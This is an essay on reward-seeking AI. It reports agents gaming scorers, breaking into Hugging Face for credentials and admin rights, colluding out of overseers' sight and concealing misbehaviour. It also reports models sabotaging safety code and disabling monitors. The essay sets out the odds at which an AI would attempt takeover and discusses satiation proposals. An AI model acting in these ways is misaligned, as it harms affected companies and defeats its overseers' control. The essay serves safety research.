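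*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, points out that AI systems that behave almost identically in training could behave in radically different ways afterwards, depending on their motives. The essay also concedes that the model does not cover how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them, which is an important omission. Developers cannot find out what an AI's motives are by giving it a real chance to take over and watching what it does, because they might not survive a bad result.

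Predictions about whether a system would limit itself depend on what it wants. A useful distinction comes from Carlsmith's work on scheming, which means behaving well in training for the sake of a hidden goal. He separates systems that want reward only within the current episode from systems whose aims extend beyond it.

| What the system wants | What it would do with an unguarded score | What would make it stop acquiring |
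|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | Raise it if that is possible before the episode ends | The end of the episode, or a score that it considers safe |
| Reward for as long as possible | Raise it and protect it | Risk, delay, or threats that resources can't reduce |
| To complete its task | Leave it alone, unless people might use it to change what the system wants | The end of the task, if it has one |
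| Nothing in particular, because it runs on habit | Whatever worked in similar situations in training | A situation in which training taught it to stop |
| A long-term goal of its own | Keep it looking good while people are still in control | Depends on the goal |

A system that wants reward only in the current episode looks like the best candidate for self-limitation, because it has the short horizon that Cohen and colleagues gave BoMAI. But it doesn't have BoMAI's sealed room, and modern AI agents can work on one task for days.

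### Training models to cheat

Researchers can't observe a model's motives directly, but they can train it to cheat and see what else changes. In one early study, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming. In rare cases, the models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward. Later experiments tested whether learning to cheat for a score also leads to other kinds of misconduct.

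*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) trained models on examples of an assistant gaming easily fooled graders in small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. The models then gamed graders in new tasks, and one also gave answers unrelated to scoring, including some about avoiding shutdown. The models learned by imitating examples, not by earning reward, so the study shows that cheating can generalise but not that reward makes it generalise.

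A November 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was closer to ordinary practice. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training process that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other tests, for example by sabotaging code for safety research.

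The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. This result is hard to explain if the misconduct came from a growing desire for reward, since the model earned reward by the same cheating either way. It fits better with the idea that a model trained to do something it understands as wrong comes to act like a character who does wrong. The main limitation is that the researchers taught the model about the tricks beforehand, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided.

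OpenAI got more mixed results. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one of which had learned to hack rewards on programming tasks. That version sabotaged oversight more often than before, while the other did so less often. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on records of reward hacking. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, the same as the comparison model, but a pattern of internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger in it.

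A 2025 benchmark called InstrumentalEval tests for instrumental goals more directly. It gives language models tasks such as making money and uses another model to check their answers for signs of instrumental goals, such as plans to copy themselves or avoid shutdown. Models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems showed more of these signs than models trained mainly on human ratings of their answers, as one would expect if training on outcomes encourages instrumental goals. But the models also differed in age, size and ability, and human ratings are also a form of reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward. The models also only described their plans and had no means of carrying them out.

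### A score that depends on how one counts cheating

Reward hacking is now common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software (METR, 2026).

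METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
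| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

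Knowing how often the model cheated on tasks it could have done honestly would help clarify its motives. A model that cheats only when it is stuck might care about the task and turn to cheating as a second choice. One that cheats whenever cheating is easier is closer to Turner's reward-seeker, though it might just have learned to take shortcuts. The time horizons can't separate these cases, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly. METR also thinks the instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, which suggests that the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

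METR found some reassurance in how obvious the misconduct was. If people could detect open cheating, they would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection, as in Cotra's ratchet. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

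### The break-in at Hugging Face

The following month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. OpenAI published a technical report and let outside researchers study the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave.

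The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through shared software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

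Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags and could then produce the right flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, change how it worked, or alter their own records.

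The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs that might reveal how the scorer was built. About 700 agents joined in, and they gained access to parts of the company's internal systems and some of its private data. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and cared less about stealing answers.

AI analysts labeled the motives expressed in the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

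| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To get the target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to pick one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels in detail. The analysts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the analysts lying but weren't confident they would have noticed.

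In its technical report, OpenAI instead emphasizes cheating, saying that the agents were trying to find solutions online. An agent that submits a stolen answer leaves the scoring process intact, whereas one that studies the scorer in order to alter it is preparing to tamper with its reward. OpenAI also describes attempts to trick the evaluator, so the two reports mostly agree about what happened but differ over which motive was more important.

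The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check their records. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had. The agents spent days gaining more access to remove their doubt about the score. The AI that made 32 paperclips and kept counting them behaved similarly, because it too had reached its goal but couldn't be sure that it had.

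### Did the agents want the score?

The incident doesn't meet Turner's test for a reward-seeker. The test requires an agent to give up a chance to complete its task in order to get reward, and most of these agents had no such chance. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents seem to have turned to the message board mainly when they couldn't solve the task honestly. An agent that preferred to do the task properly would behave this way, but so would an agent that wanted only the score and found honest work the easiest way to get it.

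Learned habit explains much of what these systems do. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that produced the research model and found that cheating became more common as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, though the interface had no setting for this. It gained full control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

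This is very close to Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever came before it. An agent that has earned reward by probing broken environments will tend to do the same in the next one, whether or not it has a concept of reward. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up on a task, and that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing their surroundings.

Habit explains less well why the agents thought so much about the scorer. They formed a detailed theory of how it would judge them and planned around it, as an agent that wanted a passing mark would. But written reasoning is ambiguous evidence of a motive. An agent that writes "To pass, I need to fool the scorer" could want the score itself. It could also be using shorthand for doing the task well, imitating what people write about AIs, or treating the score as a step towards something else it wants.

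Some agents also risked their own scores to help others, by taking part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would teach the rest of the group about the test. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A reward maximiser with nothing left to lose, like the assistant that gambled in its last round, might say the same, but it would gain nothing from the sacrifice unless it cared about the other agents' scores. Others shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents exploiting others' work while contributing nothing.

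An agent that cared only about its own reward would have had no reason for most of this generosity. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have cooperated out of habit. They may also have mistaken requests from other agents for instructions. Whatever the cause, the incident supports Cohen's doubt about using reward-seeking AIs to guard one another. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

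Role-play is harder to rule out. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that band together, and some of the agents wrote as if they were in such a story. One agent's reasoning began with "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. The damage was real either way, but if the agents were role-playing, the cause would be closer to what Anthropic's experiment suggested than to a desire for reward.

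In a later experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public version of ChatGPT. A system with contextual habits would behave this way, because the instructions would bring out different habits. So would a reward-seeker that took the instructions as a sign that cheating would score badly.

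Whichever explanation is right, the narrow aim of passing a test led these agents to seek general-purpose access. They acquired wider internet access, stolen credentials, shared tools and administrator rights over the software that carried their messages. Some said that general capabilities would be useful to the group. This is the pattern Omohundro predicted, and nobody had told the agents to gather resources. But the evidence is weaker than it would be in another setting, because the task was to break into software, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour, and training had rewarded similar intrusions. An agent practised in breaking in may do so without first reasoning that access is useful for almost any goal.

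### Did any of them stop?

A few agents held back. One read about the attack, judged it malicious and refused to take part. Another gained the power to shut down or delete some of Hugging Face's machines but decided not to use it because of the ethical risk, although it kept exploring with stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group for permission. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

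These agents limited themselves for reasons unrelated to having enough reward. They seem to have applied rules about harm and honesty, which presumably came from other parts of their training. The rules were weak, since more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in, often after noting that the attack was outside their task. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

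Another agent stopped because of a calculation much like the button agent's. It had prepared a way to interfere with the scoring of its own task. Shortly before submitting its answer, it estimated that the interference would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil the task in more than 20%, so it removed the setup. A reward maximiser would do the same, but would go ahead if the odds were better.

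The agent that coordinated much of the cheating also seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face. It had hoped that the company's systems were connected to the programs the agents were supposed to break into, and it gave up on them when the other agents found no connection. Its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Giving up one source of access because it proved useless doesn't show that the agent wanted no more access.

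The attack as a whole ended for external reasons. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents then went back to attacking OpenAI's shared software and got administrator credentials for it. OpenAI didn't begin to contain them until 20 July.

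Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never joined the message board. Some may have restrained themselves, but others may have solved their task, used up their budget or failed to find the board. The investigators studied only the agents that found it.

Neither report describes an agent that stopped because it had as much reward or access as it wanted. But the incident was a poor test of whether an agent would stop for that reason. The agents on the message board believed that the scorer would fail them, so even an agent that would have stopped once it was sure of passing had a reason to keep going.

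## Could developers keep a reward-seeking AI content?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went to great trouble over a score. OpenAI couldn't have promised them that score, because the test would then have measured nothing. But when an AI does ordinary work, its developers can score it however they like, so they could guarantee it a high score before it starts. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that developers should consider this kind of satiation, which means giving an agent so much of what it wants that it has almost nothing left to gain.

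### Why a high score is cheap to grant

If an AI wants a grader to rate its work highly, its developers can satisfy it at almost no cost, since they control the grader. Some reward-seekers might want training to reinforce their actions by adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers could compute that adjustment without applying it to the model people use. Doing this for every answer would raise the cost of running the model by about 70%, which Mallen thinks might be acceptable for some important work.

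Other desires sound similar but are much harder to satisfy. An AI might want its own habits of thought to persist in the model that does the company's most important research. Or it might want reward only as a means to long-term power, and then a high score that brought no power would not satisfy it.

Mallen compares the wish for a high score to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to give people an honest way to get food. He acknowledges that the comparison also suggests a danger, since people who oppose their government have more time to organise a rebellion when they don't have to worry about food.

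There is also an argument for leaving an AI wanting more reward, because it might work harder, as a hungry dog does for treats. But a hungry dog is less obedient when its trainer can't see it or when someone has spilled food nearby. Mallen thinks AIs that do safety research will often be effectively unobserved, because people can't follow or check much of what they do.

### Finding what the AI would not gamble away

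Developers first have to find out how much is enough. Mallen suggests giving the AI real choices, on tasks like those it will do once it is in use. For each task, it chooses between:

- A guaranteed payment S, plus a small bonus for doing the task well.
- A 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment.

The first option stands for cooperation, and the second for subversion with a small risk of getting caught. The developers adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. Leaving the bonus aside, suppose that the AI wants money and can get at most $1,000. If it values money in proportion to its amount, S is $990. For the risk-averse AI in Forethought's example, with α at 0.01, S is about $460.

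The developers repeat this for different kinds of task, since an AI's preferences might differ between chatting and programming. Afterwards they give the AI S on every task unless they catch it undermining their control. The bonus gives it a reason to keep doing good work.

Some AIs might prefer the gamble however large S was. The developers could then pay with a lottery, in which a cooperative AI gets the maximum payment with probability

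p = U + (1 − U) × task score

Here U is the guaranteed chance of the maximum reward, say 0.99, and the task score runs from 0 to 1. Work that scored 0.6 would give the AI a 99.6% chance of the maximum. If the developers caught the AI trying to subvert their control, its chance would be zero.

The experiments work only for wants that developers can satisfy separately on each task. If an AI wanted developers to store its weights permanently, they couldn't honestly offer this repeatedly at different odds, because they either store the weights or don't. They would have to rely on what the AI told them or on its answers to hypothetical questions.

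### How the promise changes the gamble

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If it expects 0.3 from cooperating, it does better to attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 30%. If developers promise it 0.99 for cooperating and it is 90% sure they will deliver, cooperation is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so it does better to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 89%.

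| Value of cooperation if the developers pay | How sure the AI is that they will pay | Chance of success above which it attempts a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Certain | 30% |
| 0.99 | 50% | About 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |

Once the reward is generous, increasing it helps much less than making the AI more confident that it will receive the reward. Increasing the reward from 0.99 to 1 raises the threshold by about one percentage point, while increasing the AI's confidence from 90% to 99% raises it by about nine.

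The promise also affects smaller kinds of subversion. Suppose honest work would score 0.5, while disabling a monitor would let the AI fake work that scored 1. If its reward is just the task score, and it gets 0 when caught, disabling the monitor has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50%. If it instead gets 0.99 plus up to 0.01 depending on its score, and still gets 0 when caught, honest work earns 0.995, and disabling the monitor has the higher expected reward only if the chance of getting caught is below 0.5%. This would weaken Cotra's ratchet, because hidden overreach would no longer earn much more reward than restraint.

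But the promise would hardly affect the button agent, which wants reward for as long as possible. Raising its reward from 0.9 to 0.99 per step makes honest work worth 990 points instead of 900, so it would attempt a takeover worth 10,000 points if its chance of success was above 9.9% rather than 9%. The agent already gets nearly all the reward it can use at each step, but it can't be sure the reward will continue. Mallen's procedure is better suited to an AI that wants reward only in the current episode.

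### How large the payment has to be

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes controlling what an AI wants from controlling which options it has. Paying an AI for cooperation improves one of its options without changing its wants. Let B be the value to the AI of its best cooperative option, T the value of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, and p its chance of success. It prefers to cooperate if

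B > pT + (1 − p)F

Suppose T is 1,000, F is 0 and B is 100. The developers need to add just over 100 to B if the AI has a 20% chance of success, and just over 700 if it has an 80% chance. They also have to make the extra reward depend on cooperation, because if the AI could keep it after a takeover, takeover would become more attractive too.

Carlsmith thinks the size of the offer is probably the hardest problem for such deals. An AI that wanted a large share of the world's resources might ask for more than anyone would agree to, and would have good reason to doubt a promise that large. An AI that gets most of what it wants from a small amount is much easier to satisfy. But it may already expect to get that amount by cooperating, in which case a further offer changes little.

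Other AIs could also try to recruit a reward-seeking AI for a takeover, and developers would then have to offer it more to keep it loyal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also by Mallen, warns that if a high score is enough to win an AI over, an adversary might be able to provide one too. If developers satisfied the AI in advance, an adversary would have less to offer it.

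Carlsmith is most optimistic about short-term goods that an AI doesn't have time to get by taking over, such as better conditions where it is working. If an AI cares only about the next hour and a takeover would take a week, the takeover is worth nothing to it, so T is 0 and even a tiny offer is enough. The developers can also deliver what they offered within the hour, so the AI doesn't have to trust them for long. It might still be able to seize control of its own score within the hour, but it would gain little if it already had the maximum.

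### Wants that the developers did not find

If all of an AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, we can use Mallen's threshold to predict when it would rebel. But an AI might also have an ambitious goal that it chose not to reveal. In his example, an AI's motives are 90% a wish for reward and 10% a wish for long-term power. Once the wish for reward is satisfied, the wish for power guides the AI's choices, so it behaves almost as though power were all it wanted.

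Mallen concedes that this could be a decisive reason not to satisfy some AIs. Developers would have to be fairly confident that nearly all of an AI's unintended wants were easy to satisfy, which is harder than finding a few that are. He replies that developers already need to look for ambitious goals whether or not they try to satisfy the AI, and that the wish for reward would still make the AI more reluctant to risk getting caught. But if the remaining 10% is a wish to help people, satisfying the wish for reward might instead produce an AI that acts almost entirely on its wish to help.

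Checking an AI's motives before release might not be enough, because they can change during use. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a single copy, perhaps one with an especially ambitious task, could develop a long-term goal and pass it to other copies through shared memory. Rewards that satisfied the original motive might then have little effect.

### Overconfidence and disbelief

Whether the threshold deters the AI also depends on the AI's own estimate of its chances. With a threshold of 89%, an AI that put its chances at 95% would attempt a takeover even if its real chance was 40%. Mallen's experiments might not reveal this problem, because the developers tell the AI the odds of each gamble instead of testing how well it judges its own abilities. Mallen notes that today's AIs often confidently attempt tasks that are too ambitious for them. He would combine satiation with monitoring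 and other controls, which would still be needed to catch an AI that misjudged its chances.

Even an accurate AI might doubt that developers would give it the rewards they promised. Developers have so much influence over what an AI believes that it could reasonably suspect them of planting its memories of past rewards. It might also expect them to stop rewarding it once they no longer needed its trust. Mallen proposes that developers keep their promises even during experiments, and set up arrangements that make those promises harder to break.

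Carlsmith distinguishes between making a promise true and giving the AI enough evidence that it is true. A company can usually guarantee how it will treat an AI on its own computers this week, but a promise about the distant future depends on many other people. He thinks a very capable AI would be good at recognising genuine offers. It would presumably be good at spotting false ones too, and he points out that researchers have already made AIs offers they didn't intend to keep.

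### Would a satisfied AI stop working?

A pure reward maximiser has no dislike of effort, so it would try as hard for a bonus of 0.01 as for a reward of 1. A trained system might have other drives, such as one to finish quickly. Its desire for reward might be all that keeps it working after its code has failed the same tests ten times, so it might give up sooner if most of the reward were guaranteed.

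Some people who commented on Mallen's draft couldn't see why satisfying an AI would make it less useful, while others were nearly certain that it would. Mallen thinks developers can measure the effect before they release a model, and that a little extra training might remove it. But he also sees a risk in that training, because an AI that learned to try very hard for the bonus might come to care about it so much that the guaranteed payment no longer satisfied it.

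He adds that laziness would be somewhat reassuring, because an AI that doesn't pursue its score hard enough to earn a small bonus seems unlikely to pursue it by taking over. This argument is reasonable while the AI trusts the promise, since the bonus and the takeover each offer it only about 0.01 more than it already has. If it stopped trusting the promise, it would have much more to gain from a takeover, so its laziness over the bonus would be weak evidence about what it would do.

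Satisfying the AI might also improve its work, especially where people can't judge the result. An AI that wants a high score has a reason to make safety research look convincing whether or not it is correct. If its score is guaranteed, any wish it has to help has more influence over what it does. For such work, Mallen suggests dropping the bonus, so that the AI has no reason to think about what graders will notice.

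He accepts that satisfying the AIs would have drawbacks. Misbehaviour by unsatisfied AIs alerts people to danger and gives researchers real examples to study, and there would be less of it. Developers might also dismiss a serious warning sign as another harmless want.

### Asking Claude what it wanted

Mallen tried the method informally on Claude Opus 4.6. He showed it a draft of his proposal and asked it to explain how the Stamp Act was relevant to the American Revolution. It could choose either $50 for a charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

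In one conversation, Claude chose the charity but said it wasn't confident that it had stable preferences. The choice revealed little anyway, because Mallen had limited the second option to $50 and, as he later noted, this meant it could be no better than the first. He raised the limit to $60 for the other conversation, and Claude declined to choose. Even if it had wanted only to maximise the donation, it would have had no reason to gamble, because a 90% chance of $60 averages $54, less than the $55 that a good answer would have earned for certain.

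A summary of Claude's reasoning included the statement "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". Mallen thinks this may mean Claude saw such a desire as unwelcome and so had a reason to deny it. Two conversations can't settle that. Mallen's full procedure would rely on many choices with real consequences rather than on what a model says about itself.

### A want that developers choose in advance

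So far, the developers have had to discover what training made the AI want. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposed choosing beforehand what it will want. When a flawed reward encourages a model to cheat, training strengthens whatever motives led to the cheating. A spillway motivation is meant to give training a harmless motive to strengthen, much as a dam's spillway safely releases excess water before it can damage the dam.

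Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would therefore teach the model to want a high score on its current task. They could do this with example responses, invented documents about the model, or a written description of its character. If the model later cheated, they hope training would strengthen this want rather than a desire for power. Once the model was in use, they would tell it that any harmless action would receive the maximum score, so the want should no longer affect its behavior.

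The score in this proposal isn't a number stored in a computer. It is whatever the developers' scoring rule would assign to the work, much as a student can take pride in having earned a good grade even if the teacher writes down the wrong one. An AI that wanted this kind of score would gain nothing by overwriting its record, so it would have no motive for the usual kind of wireheading. The want should also have several other features:

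- The maximum score satisfies it completely.
- It comes with a readiness to believe what the developers say about scoring.
- It doesn't change during use unless the developers change it.
- It concerns only the current episode.
- It ignores scores offered by anyone the developers haven't approved.

A reward-seeking AI's wants are limited if the maximum score fully satisfies them and they concern only the current episode. Its readiness to believe developers is more awkward, because it would be content even if they were lying. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues against relying on deception, since AIs that keep learning during use would probably find out and stop trusting later promises.

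### How this differs from inoculation prompting

Anthropic's experiment, in which researchers told a model that cheating was acceptable, used a method called inoculation prompting. During training, developers include an instruction that permits or requests cheating, and they leave it out afterwards. They hope the model will associate the cheating with the instruction and behave well without it.

Redwood Research suggests using a spillway motivation as a second layer of protection, alongside an instruction that permits the model to cheat. If the model always sees that permission, it may learn to ignore the instruction and cheat regardless. A spillway motivation, which the model already has when reinforcement learning begins, might last longer. It could also replace dangerous associations that the instruction might leave in place, such as a link between cheating and a desire for power.

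The proposal could make matters worse, however. A model that thinks more about its score may start cheating earlier and more often. Wanting a score might crowd out better motives, leaving little to guide the model once it was satisfied. It might also use the skills it learned in training only when it could earn a score. And if it cheated by reflex rather than to earn a score, as the report on OpenAI's training runs suggested some models do, promising it full marks wouldn't help.

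### A first test

Researchers published the first results on 1 May, four days after the proposal, in *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* (2026). They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, on programming problems that each included a faulty test. No correct program could pass every test, but the model could see the tests and write code that just returned the expected answers.

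Beforehand, they trained it on invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI that wants a score of 1 and nothing higher. They then gave it 200 examples in which PRISM-4 was told that its score wasn't guaranteed and decided to cheat. In one, the tests required the same phrase to contain both 7 and 8 consonants. The fictional AI reasoned that an honest program would score 0, so it listed the expected answers instead. (Even that would have failed, since no program could return both.)

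During reinforcement learning, the researchers kept telling the model that its score wasn't guaranteed. Afterwards they told it that it would get full marks whatever it did, and measured how often it still cheated on new problems. They also tried inoculation prompting for comparison.

| Method | How often the model cheated afterwards |
|---|---|
| Spillway motivation, with documents and 200 examples | About 10% |
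| Spillway motivation, without the 200 examples | About 100% |
| Inoculation prompting, with the best general instruction to cheat | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompting, with an instruction that names the trick | About 0% |

The spillway method greatly reduced cheating, but only after the model had seen the examples. Those examples used the same trick that the model later learned, and developers couldn't count on such a match in practice. The comparison with inoculation prompting is also uneven, because the models trained with inoculation prompting had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The instruction that named the trick did best, but developers who already knew the trick could usually detect and penalise it.

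The model may not have been pursuing a score at all. When the researchers said its score wasn't guaranteed, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks. A commenter suggested that it might simply have learned to cheat after one message and not after the other. To check, researchers could replace both messages with ones unrelated to scores. If cheating still fell by as much, satisfaction would have little to do with the result.

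The researchers offer another explanation that doesn't involve satisfying a want. Before reinforcement learning began, the prepared model already cheated about 40% of the time when its score wasn't guaranteed, and almost never when it was. It had less cheating left to learn, so less may have carried over. Some of their 95 training runs didn't fit this pattern. They also point out that every training problem was faulty, so the model gained no useful skill and not training it at all would have worked best.

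### When the AI could simply take over

Even if later experiments go better, Mallen doesn't expect satiation to work for AIs that are vastly more powerful than humanity. An AI that completely trusted the developers' promise of a 0.99 reward would still gain by attempting a takeover once its chance of success was above 99%. The developers could promise it the full reward of 1, but it could never be certain that they, or whoever replaced them, would continue to provide it.

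*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the resulting danger "outcome enforcement". Once an AI is capable enough, the most reliable way for it to get even something easy to provide is to take control of whatever provides it. The button agent has much the same reason to remove people who might lift the button. Mallen's more limited hope is that satisfied AIs that can't yet overpower their developers might do enough good safety research to help people build better-motivated successors.

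An AI of this kind would be content because its developers had found or created a want they could satisfy, kept promises it believed, and prevented it from becoming powerful enough to do better alone. Maximising reward guarantees none of these conditions. If new owners bought the company and announced that they would stop giving the AI what it wanted, it could go back to gambling at a 30% chance of success without any change in its motive.
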